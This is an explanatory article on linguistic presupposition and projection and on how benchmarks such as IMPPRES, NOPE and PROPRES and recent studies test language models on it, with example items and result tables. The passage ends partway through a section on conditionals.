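# Testing whether large language models grasp presupposition and other meaning beyond truth conditions

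## What a sentence takes for granted, and how a model can be asked about it

A presupposition is information that a sentence takes for granted rather than asserts. Someone who says "Theo's wife stopped smoking" asserts that she no longer smokes, and presupposes that Theo has a wife and that she used to smoke. Philosophers have discussed presupposition since Gottlob Frege in 1892, and linguists took it up in earnest around 1970. It is one of several kinds of meaning that go beyond a sentence's truth conditions, which are how the world must be for the sentence to be true.

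Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text whose writers presupposed something in almost every line. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, suggest that this may leave patterns in the text from which a model could learn what writers assume. To test whether models have done so, researchers have mostly given them the kinds of sentences that linguists use to study human speakers.

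### The embedding test

"Theo stopped smoking" entails that Theo used to smoke and that he does not smoke now. Entailments are conclusions that must be true whenever the sentence is true. These two can be told apart only when the clause is embedded, meaning placed under a negation, a question, a modal such as "might", or an "if".

| Sentence | Theo used to smoke | Theo does not smoke now |
|---|---|---|
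| Theo stopped smoking. | follows | follows |
| Theo didn't stop smoking. | follows | lost |
| Did Theo stop smoking? | follows | lost |
| Theo might have stopped smoking. | follows | lost |
| If Theo stopped smoking, his doctor is happy. | follows | lost |

A person who asks "Did Theo stop smoking?" assumes that Theo used to smoke and asks whether he still does. Linguists call the survival of that assumption in a question projection, and the word responsible for it, here "stop", a trigger. In *What projects and why*, Simons, Tonhauser and colleagues (2010) put "Carla stopped smoking" through the same four embeddings in English and Paraguayan Guaraní. In both languages, the implication that Carla used to smoke survived, but the implication that she stopped did not.

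Many common words and constructions trigger presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists verbs such as "know", clauses with "before" and "after", definite descriptions ("the Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago"), constructions like "It was Jesus who set me free", and several others, but calls this a small sample.

Negation alone is a poor test for presupposition. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, which looks like projection, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker has not. Negation is also difficult to use with "too", because in "Fred didn't kiss Betty, too" it is hard to tell whether "not" applies to "too" or the other way round. The encyclopedia therefore recommends trying several embeddings before calling anything a presupposition.

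Projection is also a default that a speaker can override. "Theo didn't stop smoking, because he never smoked" is acceptable, whereas "Theo stopped smoking, but he never smoked" is not. A presupposition can therefore disappear when its trigger is embedded, but not when the trigger is in a plain assertion.

This last property distinguishes presuppositions from conversational implicatures, which are suggestions that a speaker can withdraw even from a plain assertion. "Theo smoked some of the cigarettes" suggests that he did not smoke them all, but the speaker can add "in fact, he smoked them all" without contradiction. Backgrounded asides are harder to distinguish from presuppositions, since the aside in "Theo, who is Maria's neighbour, didn't stop smoking" also survives negation, but a speaker normally offers an aside as news and not as something already agreed. To show how strong this tendency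 is, Simons and colleagues point out that after "Bob and Carl are sledders" it is odd to continue with "Bob, a sledder, participated in the 2010 Winter Olympic Games", because the listener already knows that Bob is a sledder.

### Truth-value gaps or shared assumptions

The philosopher P. F. Strawson arrived at the first of the two main ideas of presupposition in 1950, while arguing with Bertrand Russell about the sentence "The king of France is bald". On Russell's analysis, the sentence is false because it entails that France has a king, and France has none. On Strawson's view, as Cohen (2008) explains in *Strawson*, a person who uses the sentence today fails to refer to anybody, so the predicate has nobody to apply to and the result is neither true nor false. This view led to the definition that one sentence presupposes another if and only if the second is true whenever the first is either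 true or false.

Under this definition, "Theo stopped smoking" has no truth value if he never smoked. The definition also implies that presuppositions survive negation, assuming that "not" turns true into false and false into true, and that negating a sentence with no truth value gives another sentence with none. "Theo didn't stop smoking" then has a truth value in exactly the cases where "Theo stopped smoking" has one, so the two sentences share their presuppositions.

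Truth-value gaps are also the weak point of Strawson's account. Cohen objects that Strawson still needs to explain why a meaningful sentence should sometimes fail to be true or false. Robert Stalnaker, the philosopher behind the other main idea, doubted in *Presuppositions* (1973) that anyone has clear intuitions about the truth value of a statement whose presupposition is false, so he refused to treat such intuitions as data. He also pointed to the word "even". On one analysis, "Even George Lakoff might be the Democratic nominee" asserts just what the sentence without "even" asserts, and adds only the presuppositions that others might be nominated and that Lakoff would be a surprise. If so, the sentence has presuppositions but gives no reason to posit a gap.

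Stalnaker proposed starting with speakers, who presuppose something by acting as if its truth were a matter of course and as if the audience recognised this. A sentence has a presupposition only in a derived sense, when using it would normally be inappropriate unless the speaker presupposed the thing in question. Strawson's truth-value gaps are one possible source of this requirement. An assertion is meant to separate the live possibilities in which it is true from those in which it is false, and a sentence with no truth value in some of them cannot do this.

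The body of shared assumptions is called the common ground. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. Acceptance is weaker than belief. People can grant a point for the sake of argument, or go along with a polite fiction, and the conversation works just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* lists many other names for the same notion or close relatives of it, including "mutual beliefs" and "tacit assumptions".

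One objection is that people constantly presuppose things their listeners did not know. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she will miss a meeting because she has to fetch "my sister" from the airport. Bob did not know she had a sister, but he accepts that she does without protest, and both of them then take it as given. The philosopher David Lewis named this accommodation. Listeners do not always accept a presupposition so quietly. If a daughter tells her father that "my fiancé and I are moving to Seattle next week" and he did not know she was engaged, he will want to discuss the engagement. Some triggers hardly allow accommodation at all. A listener who hears "Wilma is pregnant, too" out of the blue will ask who else is.

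The linguist Gerald Gazdar complained that accommodation makes the common-ground account impossible to refute, because any apparent violation can be explained as accommodation. Stalnaker replied that he was describing what speakers tend to take as common ground when they use certain expressions, not defining a relation between sentences, and that the explanation for these tendencies could differ from case to case. Gazdar's complaint still matters for test design. A listener who says nothing about an unsupported presupposition may be responding correctly, so a model's silence is not by itself a mistake.

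### A rule for updating the context

Lauri Karttunen and Irene Heim, both linguists, turned the idea of a common ground into something one can calculate with. Let the context c be the set of possible worlds, complete ways things might be, that the common ground leaves open. Accepting a simple sentence S shrinks this set to the worlds in which S is true; the shrunken set is written c + S. The rule about presupposition is a condition on this step:

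c + S is defined only if c entails the presupposition of S, that is, only if the presupposition is true in every world in c.

A context that meets the condition "admits" S, in the terminology of a lecture handout from the EGG School (2016), a linguistics summer school.

Suppose only three possibilities about Theo matter: he quit, he still smokes, or he never smoked. If the parties already accept that he used to smoke, then c = {quit, still}, and updating with "Theo stopped smoking" gives {quit}. If they have no idea about his past, then c = {quit, still, never}. The presupposition that he used to smoke is false in "never", so the update has no result.

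For negation the rule is a subtraction:

c + not-S = c − (c + S)

To update the context c = {quit, still} with "not S", we first compute c + S, which is {quit}, and then subtract it from c, leaving {still}. This calculation requires c + S to be defined, so every condition that S places on the context is also a condition for "not S", and negation inherits the presupposition. Negation does not preserve the ordinary entailment that Theo doesn't smoke now, because the subtraction removes the world in which he has quit and leaves the one in which he still smokes.

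The same arithmetic yields the exceptions. In the wider context {quit, still, never}, the update fails unless the listener accommodates the presupposition, which can be done in two places. In global accommodation, the listener removes "never" at the start and then proceeds as before, ending with {still}. In local accommodation, the listener removes "never" only while computing c + S, then subtracts the result from the full original set. This gives {quit, still, never} − {quit} = {still, never}, meaning that either Theo still smokes or he never did. "Theo didn't stop smoking, because he never smoked" needs this second reading. Simons, in *On Heim’s approach to the Projection Problem for Presuppositions*, works through the two options with "The king of France does not have a son".

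Theorists widely agree that listeners prefer the global reading, and studies of how fast people process the two readings support this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "sad and somewhat embarrassing truth" that nobody really knows why the preference exists. A test that counts "Theo used to smoke" as the correct inference from "Theo didn't stop smoking" therefore rewards the strongly preferred reading, and a model that leaves open whether Theo ever smoked has chosen another reading that English allows.

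The rule also should not be read as a description of how people process sentences. Simons finds it implausible that people carry out these update procedures in any but the simplest cases, and suggests that local accommodation may just be a formal way of listing the available readings. A model whose answers match the rule has given the right answers, but the match doesn't show how it reached them. Sentences with "if" need a further rule, which often predicts weaker inferences than people actually draw.

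Simons and colleagues argue that content projects because it is off the main point of the utterance, or, in their term, not at issue, rather than because it is in the common ground. They identify the main point by the question that the speakers are currently trying to answer. Suppose a nutritionist who has visited a school is asked "What most surprised you about the first graders?" and replies "They didn't know that you can eat raw vegetables". Learning whether the children knew this would help to answer the question, but learning whether raw vegetables are edible would not. On this view, "not" therefore applies only to the children's knowledge, and the content that raw vegetables are edible projects.

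The proposal is attractive because it covers more cases, including asides, which project even though nobody needs to have accepted them beforehand. The context rule was not designed to handle these. Partly for this reason, Roberts and Simons prefer the neutral term "projective content" to "presupposition". The two views also differ over what a test item must contain. If projection comes from a requirement attached to the trigger, an isolated sentence is enough to test for it. If projection depends on the question under discussion, an isolated sentence leaves out relevant context, which people or models may fill in differently.

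### Three ways of questioning a model

Researchers put these sentences to models in three main formats. The question "Did Theo stop smoking?" can serve for all of them.

In natural language inference (NLI), the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment, contradiction or neutral. The label "entailment" is looser here than in logic. It applies when a typical reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true, and this lets presuppositions in, even those of a question, which strictly speaking entails nothing. Jeretič and colleagues built IMPPRES, a set of more than 25,000 such pairs, from templates. Its presupposition part covers eight kinds of trigger, with 100 groups of 19 pairs for each. Items for Theo on the same pattern would look like this:

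| Premise | Hypothesis | Expected label |
|---|---|---|
| Did Theo stop smoking? | Theo used to smoke. | entailment |
| Did Theo stop smoking? | Theo never smoked. | contradiction |
| Did Theo stop smoking? | Amy used to smoke. | neutral |
| Did Theo stop smoking? | Theo stopped smoking. | neutral |

The last row is a control item, which tests a skill the other items also need. A model that overlooked the question form and read every premise as a plain statement would get the first row right by accident, but it would also wrongly answer "entailment" on the control. Jeretič and colleagues therefore count a correct answer as evidence of projection only if the model passes the matching control and also recognises the presupposition of the plain, unembedded sentence. They also note that the premise appears without any surrounding conversation. What it presupposes is usually new to the reader,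 so choosing "entailment" amounts to accommodation.

A judgement or rating prompt questions the model in ordinary language, much as a psychologist would question a volunteer. One such prompt is "Maria asks, 'Did Theo stop smoking?' On a scale from 0 to 100, how certain is Maria that Theo used to smoke?" A second prompt asks how certain Maria is that Theo does not smoke now. A model that follows the human pattern should give a high number to the first and a clearly lower one to the second. Prompts of this type can also be metalinguistic, meaning that the model judges the sentences themselves, for instance whether "Theo has never smoked. Did he stop smoking last spring?" sounds natural. A numerical scale suits verbs whose presuppositions project more or less strongly, because three labels cannot record those differences in strength.

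The third format does without any instruction. A language model assigns a probability to each next word (more exactly, to each word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole string. For a string s made up of pieces w₁ to wₙ, after a context k:

P(s | k) = P(w₁ | k) × P(w₂ | k, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | k, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The researcher then compares the same string after two contexts. Let context A be "Theo smoked for ten years" and context B "Theo has never smoked in his life", and let the string be "Did he stop smoking last spring?" Context A satisfies the presupposition and context B contradicts it, so a model sensitive to the presupposition should find the question more probable after A. The words of the question are identical in the two cases, which rules out a difference due to their general frequency. It does not rule out that any mention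 of smoking is simply likelier after a sentence about a smoker. A control string takes care of that: "Did he talk about smoking last spring?" presupposes nothing about Theo's habits, and the preference for context A should be smaller with it than with "stop". In logarithms, which turn the products into sums, the prediction is that

[log P(stop | A) − log P(stop | B)] − [log P(talk | A) − log P(talk | B)] > 0

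where "stop" and "talk" stand for the two whole questions. What this measures is whether the sentence fits its context, which is close to Stalnaker's requirement on the common ground. The NLI item and the certainty rating measure something else, namely what a reader concludes from the sentence once somebody has used it.

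## Does the presupposition survive negation, questions and modals?

Three English datasets published between 2020 and 2023, IMPPRES, NOPE and PROPRES, turn the embedding test into an NLI task. Most of the models tested could not follow instructions, so the researchers first trained them further (fine-tuned them) on ordinary NLI pairs. Those models are now outdated, but later studies have kept the test design. NOPE and PROPRES also record how people answered.

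### IMPPRES: eight triggers from templates

The table below shows an example of each of the eight triggers in IMPPRES. Jeretič and colleagues tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after fine-tuning it on MultiNLI, a large collection of NLI pairs. The last column shows how often BERT labelled the presupposition "entailment" when the trigger appeared in a plain sentence.

| Trigger | Premise | Presupposition | BERT |
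|---|---|---|---|
| "only" | Only Lucille went to Spain. | Lucille went to Spain. | always |
| possessive | Bill's handyman won. | Bill has a handyman. | always |
| cleft (existence) | It is Sandra who disliked Veronica. | Someone disliked Veronica. | always |
| embedded question | Sue learned why Candice testified. | Candice testified. | usually |
| change of state | The cat escaped. | The cat used to be captive. | unreliably |
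| cleft (uniqueness) | It is Sandra who disliked Veronica. | Exactly one person disliked Veronica. | almost never |
| "both" | Both flowers that bloomed died. | Exactly two flowers bloomed. | almost never |
| "all" with a number | All six roses that bloomed died. | Exactly six roses bloomed. | almost never |

BERT failed wherever the presupposition involved a number, possibly because of the word "exactly". Jeretič and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI's writers used the word mostly in neutral hypotheses. If so, BERT may simply have learned to answer "neutral" when it appears.

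The eight triggers have 15,200 pairs between them. Each group of 19, which Jeretič and colleagues call a paradigm, combines five forms of one sentence with three hypotheses and adds four controls. This is a complete one:

| Premise | Jo has a cat. | Jo doesn't have a cat. | Amy has a cat. | Control: Jo's cat yawned. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo's cat yawned. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | (not used) |
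| Jo's cat didn't yawn. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | contradiction |
| It's possible that Jo's cat yawned. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | neutral |
| Did Jo's cat yawn? | entailment | contradiction | neutral | neutral |
| If Jo's cat yawned, it's OK. | entailment | contradiction | neutral | neutral |

Embedding the sentence changes only the labels in the control column. All the labels come from linguistic theory, and Jeretič and colleagues did not check them against human answers. The "if" sentences all end in much the same harmless way. *Let's CONFER* (2025) notes that this avoids the difficulties conditionals usually raise.

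BERT passed every negation control and most of the other controls. In the paradigms where it passed the matching control and recognised the presupposition of the plain sentence, it labelled the embedded presupposition "entailment" at least 80% of the time and the negated presupposition "contradiction" more than 90% of the time.

But a model that ignores word order also did well. This "bag-of-words" model adds up numerical representations of the words in each sentence, and it got at least 90% of the embedded presuppositions right. This is partly because of the filter. The model scored at or below chance on the controls, so the 90% covers only the paradigms it happened to pass. Jeretič and colleagues add that a trigger usually introduces its presupposition wherever it appears in the sentence, so a model can do well by detecting the trigger and ignoring the rest. IMPPRES has no items designed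 to detect this strategy.

No model reliably beat chance on neutral pairs like "Did Jo's cat yawn?" and "Amy has a cat". Anyone who understands why the question suggests that Jo has a cat should see that it suggests nothing about Amy. BERT may therefore have succeeded on "Jo has a cat" partly because the hypothesis looks similar to the premise.

### NOPE: sentences that people wrote

Templates can produce sentences that hardly anyone would say, such as "Sabrina only reveals this pasta". For *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) took sentences from a corpus of contemporary American English, along with the two preceding sentences as context. They kept 1,279 of 2,482 candidate passages, covering ten types of trigger, including clefts, comparatives, "re-" verbs such as "reconnect", and verbs such as "begin" and "manage". They wrote out each presupposition and negated each sentence by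 hand. Negation is the only embedding in the dataset.

Here the labels come from crowdworkers, five of whom rated each presupposition on a slider from 0 ("impossible") to 100 ("certain"). Parrish and colleagues used extra items with known answers to estimate where "entailment" began for each worker (93.5 on average) and where "contradiction" ended (5.4 on average). They treated the majority label as correct. At these average cutoffs, a worker who is 90% sure of a presupposition gets the same "neutral" label as one who has no idea.

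People mostly drew the same inference from the plain and the negated sentence, but how often depended on the trigger. Negation removed the inference in 2.4% of items with temporal clauses ("before being swept by the Atlanta Braves") and 2.5% of those with "both" and similar words. The figure was 21.0% for change-of-state verbs. For example, people concluded from "Brother S burst into tears" that he had not been crying before, but were less sure after "Brother S didn't burst into tears", possibly because someone can cry softly before bursting into tears. The figure for clause-embedding verbs was 62.7%, which is less surprising because Parrish and colleagues deliberately included verbs such as "say" and "think", which aren't expected to presuppose their clause.

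They tested RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-V2-XLarge, two successors of BERT, both fine-tuned on four NLI datasets. The table groups the items by what people inferred and gives the percentage of labels each model got right.

| People inferred the presupposition from | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, negated | DeBERTa, plain | DeBERTa, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both versions | 89.9 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 88.6 |
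| the plain version only | 80.6 | 32.7 | 81.8 | 32.1 |
| the negated version only | 35.1 | 68.4 | 38.9 | 68.9 |

Guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time. The models did very well when the presupposition projected but no better than guessing when negation removed it. Parrish and colleagues could not tell whether the models failed to process the negation or processed it but failed to use the cues in the context. If the models failed to process it, their high scores in the first row are no evidence of projection either.

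Word overlap explains less of the result. In 200 items, Parrish and colleagues altered the presupposition slightly so that it no longer followed, for example by changing "There are two sides of town" to "There are three sides of town". Simple models did far worse on these items, but RoBERTa and DeBERTa lost much less accuracy, so they were not just answering "entailment" whenever the two sentences shared most of their words.

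### PROPRES: more embeddings, and people who disagree

Asami and Sugawara (2023), in *PROPRES*, wanted human answers for other embeddings besides negation. They first had people label 900 pairs from IMPPRES. Even for plain sentences, people gave the expected label only 66.3% of the time for change-of-state verbs. In one item, the expected label was that "Omar is hiding Ben" implies "Ben was out in the open", which needn't be true. BERT's unreliable score on these verbs in 2020 may therefore be due as much to the items as to BERT.

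They then built their own dataset, PROPRES, from templates, which let them exclude implausible presuppositions. "John didn't stop going to the restaurant" suggests that he used to go there, but "John didn't stop going to the moon" hardly suggests that he used to go to the moon. PROPRES uses six types of trigger: "again", verbs like "stop", manner adverbs like "quietly", factive verbs like "regret", comparatives, and clauses with words like "before". Each type appears in a plain sentence, under negation, in a question, with "might" and in an "if" clause. Each of these 30 combinations has 100 pairs with an affirmative hypothesis and 100 with a negative one, for a total of 6,000 target pairs. There are also 6,000 control pairs.

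People labelled 600 of the target pairs. Asami and Sugawara counted an answer as projection if the person accepted the presupposition or rejected its denial. The rate ranged from about 55% to 99.8%, depending on the trigger and the embedding. It was lowest for manner adverbs, comparatives and temporal clauses with "might", but the items with "might" received only about nine labels each, compared with an average of 57 across the dataset.

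Presuppositions triggered by manner adverbs were weak in every embedding. A speaker who asks "Did the man hurt others seriously?" may or may not take for granted that he hurt others. The speaker probably does if the stress is on "seriously", but may not if it is on "the man". Written sentences don't show stress, so readers have to supply their own.

"Again" is ambiguous under negation. "The man did not shed tears again" can mean that he had cried before and did not cry a second time, or that he had once refrained from crying and has now refrained again. Readers who choose the second meaning still project a presupposition, but a different one, so they will reject "The man had shed tears before". The rate of 75.8% for this condition therefore probably understates how strongly "again" projects.

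This table sets DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, beside people. The first three rows are from PROPRES and the others from the retest of IMPPRES.

| Trigger and embedding | People projected (%) | DeBERTa projected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "again" under negation | 75.8 | 95 |
| manner adverb under negation | 58.3 | 8.5 |
| manner adverb in an "if" clause | 62.0 | 14 |
| "only" in an "if" clause | 61.8 | 41.5 |
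| "only" with "might" | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| cleft (existence) under negation | 89.7 | 65.0 |
| "all" with a number, in a question | 82.6 | 49.5 |
| "all" with a number, in an "if" clause | 91.8 | 45.0 |

The PROPRES rows leave out questions and sentences with "might" because DeBERTa failed the controls for them. Given "Did the boy cut the tree again?", DeBERTa correctly labelled "The boy cut the tree again" neutral 97.1% of the time. But it labelled "The boy did not cut the tree again" a contradiction just as often, apparently because of the word "not". People did not do well on these controls either. They answered "entailment" for the affirmative version 46.5% of the time, perhaps because some took the question as a request to confirm something already known.

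### Which label is right when people disagree?

Jeretič and colleagues took the correct labels for their dataset from theory, while Parrish and colleagues took theirs from a majority vote. Asami and Sugawara argued that items about presupposition should have no correct label, so they instead compared how often people and models treated the presupposition as projecting.

Comparing rates is fairer than scoring a model against a theory that people themselves do not follow, but the rates are easy to misread. Suppose that people split 58 to 42 on every sentence with a manner adverb under negation. A model that returns one label per sentence would project 100% of the time if it always agreed with the majority and 0% if it always agreed with the minority, though many people give each of those answers. To reach 58%, it would have to treat similar sentences differently, even though people in this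 example split the same way on all of them. DeBERTa's 8.5% therefore can't simply be read as 50 points of error. Comparing the probability that a model gives each label with the share of people who chose it, sentence by sentence, would avoid this problem.

Gaps between models and people are most informative where people nearly agree. In more than nine in ten answers, people took "If all nine actors that left slept, ..." to imply that exactly nine actors left, while DeBERTa did so less than half the time. Neither stress nor an ambiguous "again" can explain that gap. A majority label works well for such sentences, but where people disagree, it treats the most common answer as correct and marks models down for giving another.

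### Existential presupposition in Llama and Gemma

Wörgötter, Lai and Schuster (2026), in *There Is No Spoon*, tested somewhat newer models on existential presupposition, the assumption that the things a sentence talks about exist. They compared two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, with a baseline of DeBERTa-v3-large fine-tuned on NLI data. They gave the instruction-tuned version of each open model, which is trained to follow requests, a prompt with either no examples or six. They fine-tuned the base version, which is trained only to predict text, on three NLI datasets.

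Each premise starts with a determiner, a word such as "every" or "two" that introduces a noun. Linguists call "every", "most", "the", "both" and "all" strong determiners, and "some", "no", "many", "two" and "few" weak ones. "Both unicorns hit the ball" presupposes that there are unicorns, and so does the question "Did both unicorns hit the ball?" "Two unicorns hit the ball" asserts that there are unicorns, so "Did two unicorns hit the ball?" leaves open whether there are any. A model that handles existential presupposition should therefore separate the two groups most clearly when the sentence is embedded, as in these questions.

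The 16,000 target pairs combine these ten determiners with real nouns ("student") and fictional ones ("unicorn") in plain sentences, questions, sentences with "might" and "if" clauses. The hypothesis is either "There was at least one unicorn" or "There was no unicorn". Wörgötter and colleagues left out negation because "All unicorns did not hit the ball" is ambiguous. They assigned no correct labels and instead looked for patterns they thought all theories predict. They collected no human answers, so nobody knows whether people show those patterns on these sentences.

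#### The controls

Before testing existence, they checked whether the models understood the embeddings. The hypothesis simply repeated the premise as a statement, either affirmative or negated. After "Did the unicorns hit the ball?", for instance, both "The unicorns hit the ball" and "The unicorns did not hit the ball" are neutral. Every model scored 100% on plain sentences. On the others they scored as follows:

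| Model | "if" (%) | "might" (%) | question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 69.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama, prompted without examples | 1.3 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemma, prompted without examples | 32.5 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama, prompted with six examples | 14.9 | 17.4 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, prompted with six examples | 32.7 | 38.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 100 | 95.0 | 62.4 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 100 | 96.8 | 67.1 |

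The prompted models tended to call any negated hypothesis a contradiction, so Wörgötter and colleagues analysed only the affirmative hypotheses for these models. That does not solve the problem, because half of the control hypotheses were affirmative. A model that scored 0% on the controls got all the affirmative ones wrong too, and a model that scored 6% got nearly all of them wrong. Prompted Gemma answered every question control wrongly, so by the rule that Jeretič and colleagues applied to BERT, none of its answers about questions would count as evidence of projection.

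#### Embeddings and determiners

Prompted Gemma inferred existence from 91.7% of plain sentences and 94.6% of questions, which is consistent with strong projection but also with a model that reads questions as statements. Prompted Llama's rate fell from 88.6% for plain sentences to 58.8% for questions, but was 85.5% for sentences with "might". Adding six examples to the prompt made both models' rates vary more between embeddings, but the results depended heavily on which examples were used, with standard deviations of up to 15 percentage points for Llama and 20 for Gemma.

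DeBERTa inferred existence from 86.6% of plain sentences, 87.1% of "if" sentences, 74.8% of "might" sentences and 72.2% of questions. The rates for the fine-tuned Llama and Gemma followed the same order. These two models also inferred existence consistently after strong determiners and less often after weak ones, and the differences were larger in Llama than in Gemma. The claim that fine-tuned models project presuppositions more coherently rests on these results. The models' answers are also much easier to interpret because they passed most of the controls.

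Some of the expected patterns are doubtful, though. Wörgötter and colleagues expected "no" to signal that the things named after it do not exist, and the fine-tuned models labelled "There was at least one unicorn" a contradiction more than 85% of the time. But "No student hit the ball" only denies that any student hit it, and a listener would normally assume that there were some students. The high contradiction rate looks more like a reaction to a negative word than a grasp of presupposition.

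In one exception, which Wörgötter and colleagues describe as an anomaly, DeBERTa always inferred existence when "no" appeared in an "if" clause. But these sentences were counterfactual. "If no unicorn had hit the ball, we would have begun" suggests that a unicorn did hit the ball, and therefore existed. DeBERTa's answer is reasonable, though we don't know what led to it.

Real nouns produced more existence inferences than fictional ones. The rates were 82.1% for real nouns and 68.5% for fictional ones with fine-tuned Llama, and 86.5% and 80.8% with fine-tuned Gemma. "Every unicorn" presupposes unicorns just as "every student" presupposes students, so the gap must come from what the models have learned about unicorns. People may well draw on such knowledge too, as the example about stopping going to the moon suggests.

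#### Context

A second experiment used only fictional nouns and put a sentence before the premise. "There is a world where unicorns were real" supports the presupposition, and "There is a world where unicorns were fictional" undermines it. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to the label "entailment" for "There was at least one unicorn".

The undermining sentence lowered this probability in every model. For fine-tuned Llama it fell to between 0.10 and 0.23, depending on the embedding, and for fine-tuned Gemma to between 0.15 and 0.34. The supporting sentence made little difference, probably because the probability of existence was mostly high already. Llama showed the same drop without fine-tuning. When prompted, it gave probabilities of 0.85 to 0.88 after the supporting sentence and 0.04 to 0.19 after the undermining one. Prompted Gemma changed less and still gave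 between 0.30 and 0.77 after the undermining sentence.

This shows that the models use context, but it is weaker evidence about presupposition. The opening sentence already describes unicorns as fictional, so a model could reject "There was at least one unicorn" without using the premise. However, the effect was generally stronger in plain sentences and with "might" than in questions and "if" clauses, so the premise made some difference.

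### Does fine-tuning reveal knowledge or teach the task?

Wörgötter and colleagues conclude that the base models already had some sensitivity to existential presupposition and that fine-tuning made it stable. Their main argument is that the models cannot have learned existential presupposition from the fine-tuning data, which contained no examples of it.

This seems to conflict with what Jeretič and colleagues found in MultiNLI, one of the three datasets used for the fine-tuning. They had three experts look for presuppositions and implicatures in 200 of its pairs. At least two of the experts agreed on a presupposition in only eight pairs, but almost all of these were existence presuppositions. MultiNLI is so large that the same rate across the whole dataset would give many training examples. Both findings can be true if Wörgötter and colleagues mean only that no training pair has the same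 form as their test items.

The case that BERT learned presuppositions before its MultiNLI training is stronger for triggers like "only". The experts found almost no examples of these triggers in MultiNLI, yet BERT learned to project their presuppositions. Jeretič and colleagues suggest that BERT picked up the presuppositions from ordinary text and learned from MultiNLI just that such inferences count as "entailment". But the bag-of-words model also projected presuppositions, without comparable training on text. Wörgötter and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Kabbara and Cheung in which fine-tuned models with good benchmark scores often failed on slightly altered IMPPRES items.

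Fine-tuning taught the models how to use the labels. On the controls with "might", which test ordinary entailment rather than presupposition, Llama rose from 6.0% when prompted to 95.0% when fine-tuned. The prompt may also have made the task harder than necessary, because it gave the strict logical definition of "entailment", which makes little sense for a question. The fine-tuned models had learned the looser standard from thousands of human labels.

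The prompted and fine-tuned models also differ in their starting point, since the prompted ones were instruction-tuned and the fine-tuned ones started from the base versions. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned versions on the same data would show whether the training or the starting point caused the difference in results. Measuring the base models' string probabilities, which requires no labels or extra training, could show what they knew before fine-tuning. The study shows that these models can learn to project existence presuppositions fairly consistently without training on sentences of that form. It does not establish how much of this they could do before fine-tuning, because the prompted models misunderstood too much of the task.

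### Newer models and other languages

Results for models the size of Llama 3.1 8B are a poor guide to the best models of 2026. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about irony, indirect requests, metaphor and other kinds of implied meaning in English and Mandarin. Llama 3 8B averaged 53% in English and 42% in Mandarin, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, a recent Google model, averaged 93% in both. The larger model might well pass a projection test that the smaller one fails, but *PILAPS* doesn't show whether it would, because none of the eight phenomena it covers is presupposition.

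*VakyArth* (2026), a pragmatics benchmark in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, has the same gap. It covers implicature, speech acts and three other topics. An earlier benchmark, *PUB* by Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues (2024), does include presupposition among its fourteen multiple-choice tasks.

Work on presupposition in other languages has mostly addressed different questions. *Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022) presents NLI items from the National Corpus of Polish that contrast factive verbs with non-factive ones. *When Context Misleads* (2026) measures surprisal for "again" and "too" in Dutch. Surprisal is high when a model gives a word a low probability. In the "again" sentences it matched readers' eye movements, so it was higher where people had difficulty. The study tests whether a trigger fits what came before, not whether its presupposition survives a question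 or "might".

Translating the English tests would not fill the gap. Polish and Mandarin, for example, have no equivalent of "the", so a test built around English determiners would need new items and new human answers.

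## Presuppositions in "if" sentences

In IMPPRES and PROPRES, the trigger is in the "if" clause, as in "If Jo's cat yawned, it's OK", and its presupposition projects. When the trigger is in the main clause, projection is less predictable. "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" suggests that Theo has a wife, but "If Theo has a wife, his wife hates sonnets" does not, although both contain "his wife". A model that reacts only to the trigger will treat the two sentences alike, so conditionals can reveal a strategy that negation and questions do not.

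### The context rule for conditionals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives Heim's rule for "If A, B" from her rule for negation, by treating the sentence as "not (A and not B)". Updating with "A and not B" means updating with A first and then with "not B", which gives

c + (if A, B) = c − [(c + A) − ((c + A) + B)]

To apply the rule, we take the worlds in the context c where A is true, and then pick out those where B is also true. We remove the remaining A-worlds from c because they contradict the sentence.

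In "if A, B", we update c + A (the context c after adding A) with B, rather than updating c itself. If B presupposes p, then p must be true in every world of c + A, but it may be false in worlds where A is false. The whole sentence therefore presupposes only "if A, then p", where "if" has its logical sense and the conditional is false only when A is true and p is false. If the trigger is in A instead, its presupposition must be true throughout c, because c + A is otherwise undefined. The IMPPRES sentences have their triggers in A, so their presuppositions project in full.

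Suppose that only Theo's taste and his marital status matter:

| World | Theo hates sonnets | Theo has a wife |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

If nobody knows anything about Theo, then c = {1, 2, 3, 4}. For "If Theo has a wife, his wife hates sonnets", c + A is {1, 3}. Theo has a wife in both worlds, so the context doesn't have to establish that he has one before the sentence is used. Karttunen called "if" a filter because it blocks the main clause's presuppositions that the "if" clause entails and lets others through.

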